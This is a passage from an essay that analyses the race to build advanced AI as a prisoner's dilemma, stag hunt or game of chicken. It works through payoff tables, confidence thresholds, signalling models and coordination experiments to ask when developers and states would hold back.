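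They keep p constant, though they note that AGI might become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If it did, cheating would become more attractive as AGI approached, and developers who foresaw this might start racing earlier. Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If a rival needs a year to discover that a developer is cheating, the relevant probability is the chance that AGI arrives within that year. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game.

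Repeating the game doesn't guarantee restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but both countries choose sabotage. In this model, repeated play strengthens the incentive to compete, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

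Under a grim trigger, one misunderstanding can also start a permanent race. Rosenstock describes a model of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players who defect can apologize. Cooperation can evolve if apologies lower the apologizer's payoff or are hard to fake, and if the same players meet often enough.

An outside body could also impose penalties, so that restraint wouldn't depend on retaliation alone. Abraham and colleagues cite proposals for an international consortium that would give its members access to cutting-edge models and penalize those that defected. In the one-shot example with c at 10, a penalty of between 14 and 24 for accelerating would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual trust is enough for both countries to hold back. A penalty above 24 would make it a harmony game, in which each country does better to hold back even if its rival accelerates.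 A proposal can therefore treat today's race as a prisoner's dilemma and aim to change it into a different game.

### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing isn't in a developer's interest, even if the developer wins. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe, in which only the order of the payoffs matters, and revise those payoffs in three steps.

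| Step | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No temptation, but fear remains |
| Cooperation is worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They argue that the added danger includes misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control, none of which a technical solution to controlling AI would remove by itself. Racing also leaves less time to find that solution. If AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

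Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this greater danger only when both sides race, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They could reasonably have also lowered T, the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer would face some of these risks too. Lowering the value of winning removes the temptation to race when the rival holds back, but it only makes the two choices equally good in that case, and racing is still better if the rival races.

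The game becomes a stag hunt when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this partly by the benefits of cooperation, including a lower risk of war, and they think verification and enforcement would make effective cooperation more likely. Someone who doubts that rivals can set up verification and enforcement could accept their first two changes and reject this third one.

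They also doubt that developers should assume a rival will race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, and that a country might start one by treating it as inevitable.

A defender of the prisoner's dilemma model can reply that developers act on what they believe. If a company's leaders expect an enormous prize and think the danger is small, they will race past a rival that has stopped, even if they are wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly allow for this by distinguishing actual incentives from perceived ones. Their argument then gives developers a reason to change their minds, and Askell and colleagues note that correcting mistaken beliefs can sometimes solve such a problem. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared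 only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

Persuading one side may not be enough. In RAND's example, if one country believes that c is 10 and the other believes it is 40, the first will accelerate whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what the first believes, it will accelerate too, because it expects a payoff of 20 from accelerating and −4 from holding back.

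## The case that it is a stag hunt

In that example, the second country accelerates only because it knows the first will. If it were sure its rival was holding back, it would hold back too, because accelerating alone would still risk a catastrophe that would hurt it along with everyone else. People who see the AI race as a stag hunt think every developer is in this position, or would be if it understood the risks.

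Those who see AI development as a stag hunt claim that temptation is negative, so a developer does better to hold back if its rivals do, and that fear is positive, so it does better to race if they race. They can accept much of the case for a prisoner's dilemma, including the claim about fear. However, developers in a stag hunt may still race if they distrust each other.

### Grace's three races

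*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) compares three games with invented payoffs. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than its opponent takes everything the opponent owns, which is worth 10.

In the second game, the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if anyone builds. Both players lose 10, and a player that built also loses the 1 it spent on building. In the third, the "safety-or-suicide race", building carries a 50% chance of destruction, and if the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply.

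| Grace's game | T | R | P | S | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Suicide race | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |

In the third game, a player who builds alone spends 1 and has an equal chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. A player therefore does better not to build if the opponent isn't building. If the opponent is building, a player who also builds averages −6, while one who holds back loses 10.

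With these stakes, temptation disappears once the chance of destruction passes 45%, and fear disappears above 90%. A threshold of 45% would put only very pessimistic developers in a stag hunt. But Grace points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player stood to lose 90 from destruction instead of 10, temptation would disappear at 9%.

If destruction were nearly certain, good information might be enough to stop everyone. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it.

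### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before any other country. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for running such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They adopt two assumptions from people who favour racing, without defending either:

- Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. For this to happen, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
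- States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first.

If both are true, a race could lead to war. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

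Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why a rival might not attack. The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. It might not know about the project, but a project that used so much energy, equipment and skilled labour would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare much time for safety.

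A state could also lose control of the superintelligence it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that loss of control would be more likely and more harmful if the system gave its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. If it improved fast enough to outpace all rivals, researchers would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race would leave them even less time, because states would move resources from safety to capabilities.

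Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people directing it. They could use it against the rest of their own country, for example in a coup, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one. Racing increases this risk because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (This takes the second number in each cell of their table as the row player's payoff. In the usual order, the same numbers would make a harmony game.)

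### What the argument depends on

Katzke and Futerman say a non-negligible chance of any of these dangers would make both the United States and China prefer not to build superintelligence. But a small chance is enough only if winning is worth little in itself.

In one of their examples, the United States wants to win the race only to avoid losing it. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% chance. If it were sure that China had stopped, it would stop too, because building would carry a 10% risk and holding back would carry none.

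This follows from the assumption that states put survival first. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by racing past a rival that has stopped. The value of winning, W, is then close to zero, and so is the risk needed to remove temptation, W/(W + D). This assumption about motives supports the conclusion more than any of the three dangers does. The fear comes from the assumption of a decisive military advantage, which makes holding back alone so dangerous.

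However, states may want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that military superiority through AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. If winning has benefits like this beyond avoiding defeat, the situation is a stag hunt only when the dangers of racing outweigh them even for a state that races alone.

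The danger of war passes this test fairly well. A rival that has stopped can't expect to win the race, so it loses one of the three reasons not to attack. But it could also restart its own project, which would remove the lone racer's advantage without a war.

The risk of losing control is less clear for a lone racer, which has no competitor pressing it to neglect safety and may not need a sudden leap either. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this is unlikely because rivals would see it coming and interfere. Their argument that a lone racer would have to move dangerously fast therefore depends partly on their argument that rivals would intervene.

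Concentrated power is the weakest deterrent of the three. It would harm most citizens, but the leaders deciding whether to race might expect to hold that power themselves.

The argument also applies better to states than to companies. A company seeks profit as well as survival, and its competitors can't bomb its data centres. For a company, the case for a stag hunt depends mainly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much it would lose in one.

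### Developers who might race anyway

Some developers think they can build dangerous technology more safely than anyone else. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared such a developer to someone in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. This person knows that sprinting might break the ice, but Bob might sprint, and the person expects to do it more carefully than Bob would.

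Being more careful than a rival is a reason to race only if the rival might race too. Once its rivals have stopped, a developer is tempted to race only if it thinks its own AI is safe enough in absolute terms.

That belief would be enough to tempt many companies. A state would still have to worry that its rivals might attack, since they would also fear a superintelligence under its control. *Against racing to AGI* adds that success with the first system wouldn't end the danger, because a later, more powerful one might still escape control or fall into the wrong hands.

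In Grace's third game, a lone builder facing a 1% chance of destruction would have an expected payoff of 8.8, so it would be strongly tempted to build. The loss from destruction would have to be 890, rather than 10, to remove the temptation. A state that cared only about survival would still hold back, because it would gain nothing in return for the risk. A government that valued its citizens' lives as Jones does would also hold back, unless it expected an enormous gain. A company that counted only its own profits would probably race.

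The people making the decision may also have personal reasons to race. As Grace notes in TIME, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could increase this to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately rather than never would raise their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

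A leader who cared only about living longer would therefore reject a permanent ban at almost any level of risk. If the winner shared its medicine, this leader might not mind losing the race. Permanent mutual restraint would then be the worst of the four outcomes for this leader, so the game would be neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

A temporary pause is different, because it gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would fall to 10% after two years. With Bostrom's figures and a constant yearly risk of death, launching now gives an average person 1,120 more years in expectation, while waiting gives about 1,200. That person would prefer to pause if others did. But a leader with only 10 years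 left otherwise would expect about 1,030 years by waiting, and would be tempted to launch now.

Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician, finds this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent. Bostrom's calculations include only people already alive, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. A leader who reasoned this way would be tempted to accelerate whether or not the reasoning was morally acceptable.

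**National power.** How much a state must fear losing control before it gives up a chance at supremacy also depends on whether restraint is permanent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that pause can still reach superintelligence safely. Suppose two evenly matched states are both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes everything. Once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, neither state gains by racing while the other pauses. But each still does better to race if the other races, until losing control is about 8.9 times as bad. Between these two points, the states are in a stag hunt.

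If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, a ratio of about 0.8 is enough to remove temptation. But if the winner takes everything and restraint means giving up the prize for good, the ratio has to reach about 5.7. A government that wants supremacy may therefore accept a pause but still be tempted to break a permanent ban.

A developer with good intentions may expect its own AI to do a great deal of good and a rival's to do harm. Grace describes friends who argue that racing is worthwhile even if it will probably end in disaster, because it matters so much who is in charge if humanity survives.

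Fear that a rival with bad values will win gives a developer a reason to race, but that reason disappears if the rival stops. The benefits a developer expects from its own AI are a reason to race even if the rival stops, so they can restore the temptation to defect. This reason is weaker if restraint is temporary, because the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. A developer that wants to protect democracy also has to consider whether democracy would survive if the developer won.

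Grace found that such a developer might do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. In Grace's model, each player divides its effort between capabilities and safety. Unaligned AI, which doesn't reliably act as its makers intend, has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is more likely than the developer to waste a victory or use it badly.

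The developer's best choice is nevertheless to put everything into safety, even though this leaves it no chance of winning. Its safety work helps the rival half as much as it would help the developer, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe system. The developer then has neither temptation nor fear. But this depends on the rival using the developer's research, so stopping work wouldn't have the same effect. Grace thinks the model probably isn't very good, but uses it to show that small changes in assumptions can decide whether racing makes sense.

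### What is true and what developers believe

Calling AI development a stag hunt can mean that the true risks are high enough to make racing alone a mistake, or that the people in charge believe this. Either claim can be true without the other, because leaders may misjudge the danger.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates the difference with cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling in horses doesn't show that it's a good idea.

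Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't establish either claim. It describes what well-informed states that put survival first would do if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage. People who favour racing because of that advantage have to take the dangers seriously too, but those who doubt the advantage, or want to win for other reasons, can reject the conclusion.

Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on how harmful they think losing control would be, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the declaration on frontier AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks the danger outweighs what it could gain by racing alone. Their model also gives both states the same estimate of this harm,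 and they leave differing beliefs to future work.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei couldn't arrange a mutual pause, given that they all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If each would stop once the others had, they are in a stag hunt and a pause would suit all of them. But a leader can sincerely believe the risk is huge and still think the prize justifies taking it.

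Correcting mistaken beliefs doesn't always favour restraint. Developers that overestimate the danger might hold back together until research reassures them, and then start racing.

A disaster that fell short of a global catastrophe could quickly convince developers that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Tan predicts that such "warning shots" wouldn't slow a race already under way, because the winner would still take everything. The race could continue even if the disaster convinced every developer that it was a mistake to race while the others held back. Each would still have reason to race until it believed that its rivals were also convinced and would hold back.

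## How much confidence in rivals a stag hunt requires

Developers in a stag hunt would all hold back if each could be certain that the others would too. Since they can't be certain, each has to weigh two possible mistakes. It could hold back while its rival races, and get S instead of P, or race while its rival holds back, and get T instead of R. The relative sizes of these losses determine the confidence threshold, which is the lowest probability of the rival holding back that makes holding back the better choice.

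### The threshold

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability b. Holding back then gives it bR + (1 − b)S on average, and racing gives it bT + (1 − b)P. Holding back is better if b(R − T) is greater than (1 − b)(P − S), which means that b must exceed

b* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

P − S is fear, and R − T is what a developer loses by racing when its rival has stopped. In the earlier example, the payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe, and a second racer adds no risk. If the risk of catastrophe is q, fear is 1 − q and R − T is 10q − 1, so b* is (1 − q)/(9q).

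| Risk of catastrophe | R − T | P − S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 63% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 30% | 2 | 0.7 | 26% |

At a risk just above 10%, where the stag hunt begins, a developer would have to be almost certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 12%, two developers that each saw a 75% chance of the other holding back would both race, though both would rather stop together. If the penalty for losing the race were 3 instead of 1, a developer facing a 20% risk would need 62% confidence in its rival rather than 44%.

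The stag hunts that other writers describe vary just as much. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs require only 11% confidence, because racing past a paused rival leaves a developer much worse off. In RAND's example with c at 40, the threshold is 60%, and in Grace's safety-or-suicide race it is 80%. None of these numbers is an estimate, but they vary so widely that knowing a race is a stag hunt does little to help predict whether developers will hold back.

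A developer also has to consider how its rival sees it. In the model in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), each of two players is either "normal", with stag hunt preferences, or "bad", and always chooses the aggressive action. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if each player thinks the chance that the other is bad is at most 1 − b*. In the example, that limit is about 19% when the risk of catastrophe is 12%, and about 56% when the risk is 20%.

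Suppose the risk is 12% and everyone knows that developer A would hold back if B did, but A sees a 25% chance that B is committed to racing. A races to protect itself. B expects this and races too, even if it would have preferred to hold back. Mutual restraint therefore requires trust in both directions. Even when both players are below the limit, a mutual race remains an equilibrium.

Restraint can be easier if one developer chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own. Suppose B will match A's choice unless B is committed to racing. If A races, both race. If A holds back, either B does too or B is a committed racer and defeats A. At a 12% risk, A needs only 45% confidence that B is willing to hold back, instead of 81%.

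This assumes that A's position does not worsen while it waits for B's response, and that B always recognizes A's restraint. If B mistook A's restraint for racing 30% of the time, A would need 64% confidence in B.

### The less risky choice

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance to compare equilibria like these. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. Holding back is therefore risk-dominant if b* is below 50%, or equivalently, if R − T is greater than P − S.

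In the example, this happens when the risk of catastrophe is above about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both developers like mutual restraint best, but racing is the less risky choice for each. If the penalty for losing were 3 instead of 1, racing would remain the less risky choice up to a 25% risk.

Risk dominance matters more when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Morris and Shin explain this in *Global Games* (2000) with two firms deciding whether to invest. A firm that doesn't invest gets 0. One that invests gets θ if the other firm invests too, and θ − 1 otherwise. If both firms know that θ is, say, 0.3, both investing and neither investing are equilibria.

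Now suppose each firm has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. A firm with an estimate below 0 stays out whatever it expects the other to do. A firm with an estimate just above 0 sees about an even chance that the other's estimate is lower and that the other will stay out. Investing would then lose the firm about 0.5 on average, so it stays out too.

This raises the minimum estimate at which a firm might invest. A firm with a slightly higher estimate now sees an even chance that the other is below the new minimum, so it stays out too. The argument repeats until the estimate reaches 0.5, where an even chance that the other firm invests is just enough to make investing worthwhile. A matching argument works downwards from 1, above which a firm would invest whatever the other did.

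Firms therefore invest if their estimate is above 0.5 and stay out if it is below, however small the errors are. Investing becomes risk-dominant at 0.5. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), the source of this example, proves that players follow risk dominance in two-by-two games of this kind as the errors shrink towards zero.

AI developers also have to estimate the danger for themselves. In the running example, a developer that puts the risk below 10% races regardless of what its rival does. One with an estimate just above 10% would hold back only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too. But it sees an even chance that the rival's estimate is lower than its own, so it races as well. The same reasoning then applies to successively higher estimates, up to about 18%.

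This reasoning doesn't work downwards from the top, because fear never disappears in this example. So slight private doubts are enough to make developers race below 18%, while above that they might all hold back or all race.

### How mistrust spreads

Doubts about a rival's motives can have a similar effect. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) consider two states that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. Nearly all states would prefer that neither side armed, but a few have such low costs that they would arm whatever their rival did.

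Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses 10 if only its rival arms, and gains 0.08 minus the cost of arming if it alone arms. Each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A state with a cost below 0.08 always arms, so each state has a 1% chance of being a committed armer.

A state that sees a 1% chance of facing an armed rival will arm as a precaution if its own cost of arming is below about 0.18. That raises the chance that a state arms to 2.2%. Its rival can work this out, which raises the chance to 3.8%, then 5.7%, and after 14 steps every state arms. These are steps in reasoning about what the other side must be thinking, so they take no time and require no provocation.

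The spiral doesn't always run to the end. Baliga and Sjöström show that it does if, for every cost level c, the chance that a rival's cost is below c is at least c divided by the loss from being unarmed. If states with low costs are rare enough, this condition fails and the spiral can stop, because a state with a higher cost is unlikely to face a low-cost rival.

A spiral also requires mistrust on both sides. If players committed to arming are rare and one side's preferences are common knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which both sides almost always refrain. An AI developer that could make its motives fully transparent might therefore stop a spiral even if its rival's motives stayed hidden. This wouldn't help in the earlier case, where a 25% chance that B was committed to racing was enough on its own to make A race.

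### When talk helps

A developer gives up nothing by promising to hold back. Every developer wants its rivals to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so they might all promise restraint without any of them believing the others. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which cheap talk works. Before choosing, each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk:

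- States most inclined to arm say "dove", hoping to arm against a rival that doesn't.
- States somewhat inclined to arm say "hawk".
- The large majority, which are reluctant to arm, say "dove" and mean it.

If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, because the message shows that neither is committed to arming. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only those most inclined to arm do so.

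States in the middle group care most about matching their rival, and saying "hawk" removes any doubt about what will follow. Their honesty also helps the sincere doves, because the spiral spread through states that were somewhat inclined to arm, and a state that hears "dove" knows its rival isn't one of them.

When few enough players are committed to arming, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, but a player that falsely promises restraint sometimes exploits one that promises it sincerely. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's, which Hitler signed without intending to respect it.

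AI developers may not settle on such a code, and the same model has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Talk also can't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation may also fail when the two sides are unsure about a fact that affects both. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), two states have slightly inaccurate private information about whether military technology has put them in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Both may be sure that it is a stag hunt, and sure that the other is sure, but at some further level of beliefs about each other's beliefs they are no longer certain. If defection is the less risky choice in the stag hunt, neither state ever cooperates.

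Acharya and Ramsay find that talk doesn't restore cooperation when only one state can speak. They prove that it also fails when both can speak but each has only two possible messages, if the confidence threshold is above 87.5%. They leave open whether richer conversations would help. If mutual cooperation is the less risky outcome, states can cooperate without talking.

AI developers have both kinds of doubt. They may wonder whether a rival's leaders want to win at any cost, and also how dangerous AI is and what their rivals believe about the danger. Promises address the first doubt better than the second. A public assessment of the risk could do more than private research to address the second because, as Morris and Shin point out, each player also learns from public information what the others have learned.

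### Signals that a racer would not send

Actions can be more convincing than promises if they require some sacrifice. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. A good signal is therefore one that only a trustworthy player would be willing to send.

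*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model in which the first round can have lower stakes than the second. "Benign" players have stag hunt preferences and "hostile" players have prisoner's dilemma preferences. The second-round payoffs in the paper's experiment were as follows.

| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1 | $0.67 |
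| Defects alone | $0.67 | $1 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Cooperates alone | $0 | $0 |

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and both rounds have the same stakes. Cooperating in the first round costs a hostile player 33 cents, whatever its partner does. It may fool a benign partner into cooperating in the second round, but that chance is worth only about 22 cents on average, so a hostile player who pretends to be benign loses money on average.

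A benign player loses only about 11 cents on average by cooperating in the first round, because it does better by cooperating whenever its partner is benign too. It expects to gain 22 cents in the second round by finding such a partner, so it cooperates.

If the first round had less than two thirds of the second round's stakes, hostile players would sometimes pretend to be benign. If it had more than twice the second round's stakes, benign players wouldn't take the risk. The less the players trust each other, the lower the first round's stakes have to be.

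Rosenstock argues that an AI developer's statement of ethical commitment signals good intentions only if it goes together with good behaviour. A useful test is how easily a developer could send the signal without behaving as it implies. Agreeing to an independent audit could pass this test if the auditors could see enough to catch a developer that was racing in secret.

Postponing a large training run could also work as a signal, provided rivals could verify the delay. A developer that hoped to overtake a paused rival would lose the lead it wanted, while one that preferred mutual restraint would give up less. Anthropic's delay of its next model's pre-training could be such a signal. But rivals learn little from a delay if the developer would have waited anyway, for example because its new chips weren't ready. And an open-ended halt might be too great a sacrifice even for a developer that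 wanted everyone to stop.

### Coordination in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested how people handle this kind of uncertainty when money is at stake. Groups of 14 to 16 students played a version of the stag hunt several times without communicating. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and earned 20 cents more for each level of the lowest effort in the group and 10 cents less for each level of their own.

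Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone knew the payoffs, and nobody could gain by choosing less than the rest of the group.

The large groups still failed. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that students began with a wide range of efforts, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing the lowest. Harsanyi and Selten's own theory predicts the opposite, because it ranks the equilibrium everyone prefers above the less risky one.

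The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% of students reached the highest level by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds. Their earlier cooperation had apparently given them little confidence that others would cooperate once effort was costly.

Pairs that stayed together did much better with the same payoffs, and 90% of students in them reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students changed partners each round, their choices showed no clear trend.

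In a pair, a student needs to be at least 50% confident that the partner will choose 7 to justify choosing 7 over 1. In a group of 15, the student needs the same confidence that all 14 others will choose 7. If they choose independently, that means being about 95% sure of each one. The results are therefore more encouraging for two developers that deal with each other repeatedly than for a larger field.

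Yoder and Haynes tested whether costly signals improve coordination. They had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the two-round game with randomly assigned partners. They told players the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and varied the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round.

Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts. At the lowest stakes, benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes they made up nearly 85%, but fewer benign players were willing to take the risk.

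The effect was smaller than the theory predicts. In theory, two benign players can always reassure each other if the first-round stakes are right, however little they trust each other at the start. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The players were strangers playing for small sums. The leaders of AI companies know much more about one another, but they have far more to lose by misjudging a rival.

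## The case that it is a game of chicken

As a developer grows more confident that its rival will hold back, it becomes more willing to hold back too if the game is a stag hunt, but more willing to race if the game is chicken.

The worst outcome for a developer in a stag hunt is holding back alone (S), whereas in chicken it is a mutual race (P). In chicken, a developer facing a rival determined to race would therefore rather hold back and lose than race too.

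### What would have to be true of AI

Yielding to a racing rival makes sense only if it greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It could do so if most of the danger comes from competition, since two closely matched developers might skip tests, release systems they don't understand, or attack each other's projects.

Racing alone must also be fairly safe, or nobody would be tempted to do it. Chicken therefore fits the view that AI is manageable if it is developed carefully but very dangerous if it is rushed. The view that AI would be very dangerous whoever built it fits a stag hunt or harmony.

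### Who yields?

In the earlier example of chicken, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one developer races and 20% if both do. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −1.8, −1.8 |

In one equilibrium A races and B yields, because B would rather lose 1.4 than 1.8. In another, B races and A yields. Each developer wants to be the one that races, and the payoffs don't determine which one will.

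There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer races with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. If B races with probability p, A expects 0.5(1 − p) − 1.8p from racing and −1.4p from holding back. These are equal when

p = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)] = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4)

which is about 56%. Companies don't decide on training runs by rolling dice, but the probability can also describe how unsure each developer is about what the other will do.

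In this equilibrium, both developers race about 31% of the time and exactly one races about 49% of the time, so at least one races about 80% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is about 8.6%, and each developer's expected payoff is −0.78.

The two developers would do better to toss a coin in public and let the winner race. Each would then have an expected payoff of −0.45, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 5%. The loser would have no reason to break the agreement, since it would rather hold back than have both race. Both holding back would be better still, but each developer would then be tempted to race.

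A more dangerous mutual race can make a catastrophe less likely. If the risk of catastrophe when both race rises from 20% to 30%, P falls to −2.7 and each developer races only 28% of the time. The overall risk then falls from 8.6% to 4.3%. This happens only if both developers know about the extra danger. If only one knew, it would yield and its rival could race.

### Commitment and brinkmanship

Each developer would like to settle the outcome by choosing first. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which covers cases ranging from threats of massive retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, Schelling explains that a firm commitment is equivalent to moving first. If A has visibly bound itself to race, B gets −1.4 by yielding and −1.8 by racing, so it yields.

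The difficulty is making such a commitment believable, because A would regret it if B raced too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible:

- binding oneself irrevocably
- putting up something valuable as a forfeit
- making the other side unsure what would be rational
- appearing to be irrational, or actually being so

An AI company might sign contracts for chips and electricity that would ruin it if its data centres stood idle. A government might stake its reputation on being first. Leaders who dismiss the danger may also have an advantage, whether or not they mean it, because a rival that believes them has more reason to yield. But if both sides commit before either sees that the other has, neither can back out.

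The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared chicken and the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics in a 1971 article. According to *The Deterrence Project*, a catalogue of the research behind the article, it began as a working paper in a programme that produced in-depth studies of thirteen crises.

In a crisis, chicken and a prisoner's dilemma can look alike to outsiders. A government that refuses to back down may truly prefer a fight to giving way, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may be playing chicken and hoping that the other side gives way first. A player in chicken therefore has reason to act as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, an AI developer that says it will race whatever its rivals do may truly prefer racing to giving way, or it may be hoping that its rivals give way first.

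A threat of certain disaster is hard to believe when the person making it would also be destroyed. Schelling's example is a person in a boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other passenger won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking so that the boat *might* tip over, the other has a good reason to row.

Schelling describes a "threat that leaves something to chance". The person making it doesn't have to choose disaster, because disaster could happen by accident. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a risk. Schelling pictures the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. Nobody on it can tell exactly how likely they are to slip, and whoever slips will drag the other side down too.

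The risk has to be large enough to frighten the other side but small enough for the threatener to bear while it waits. A 1% chance of disaster each week might seem tolerable, but over a year it adds up to about 41%. Surviving for a while proves little, and Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

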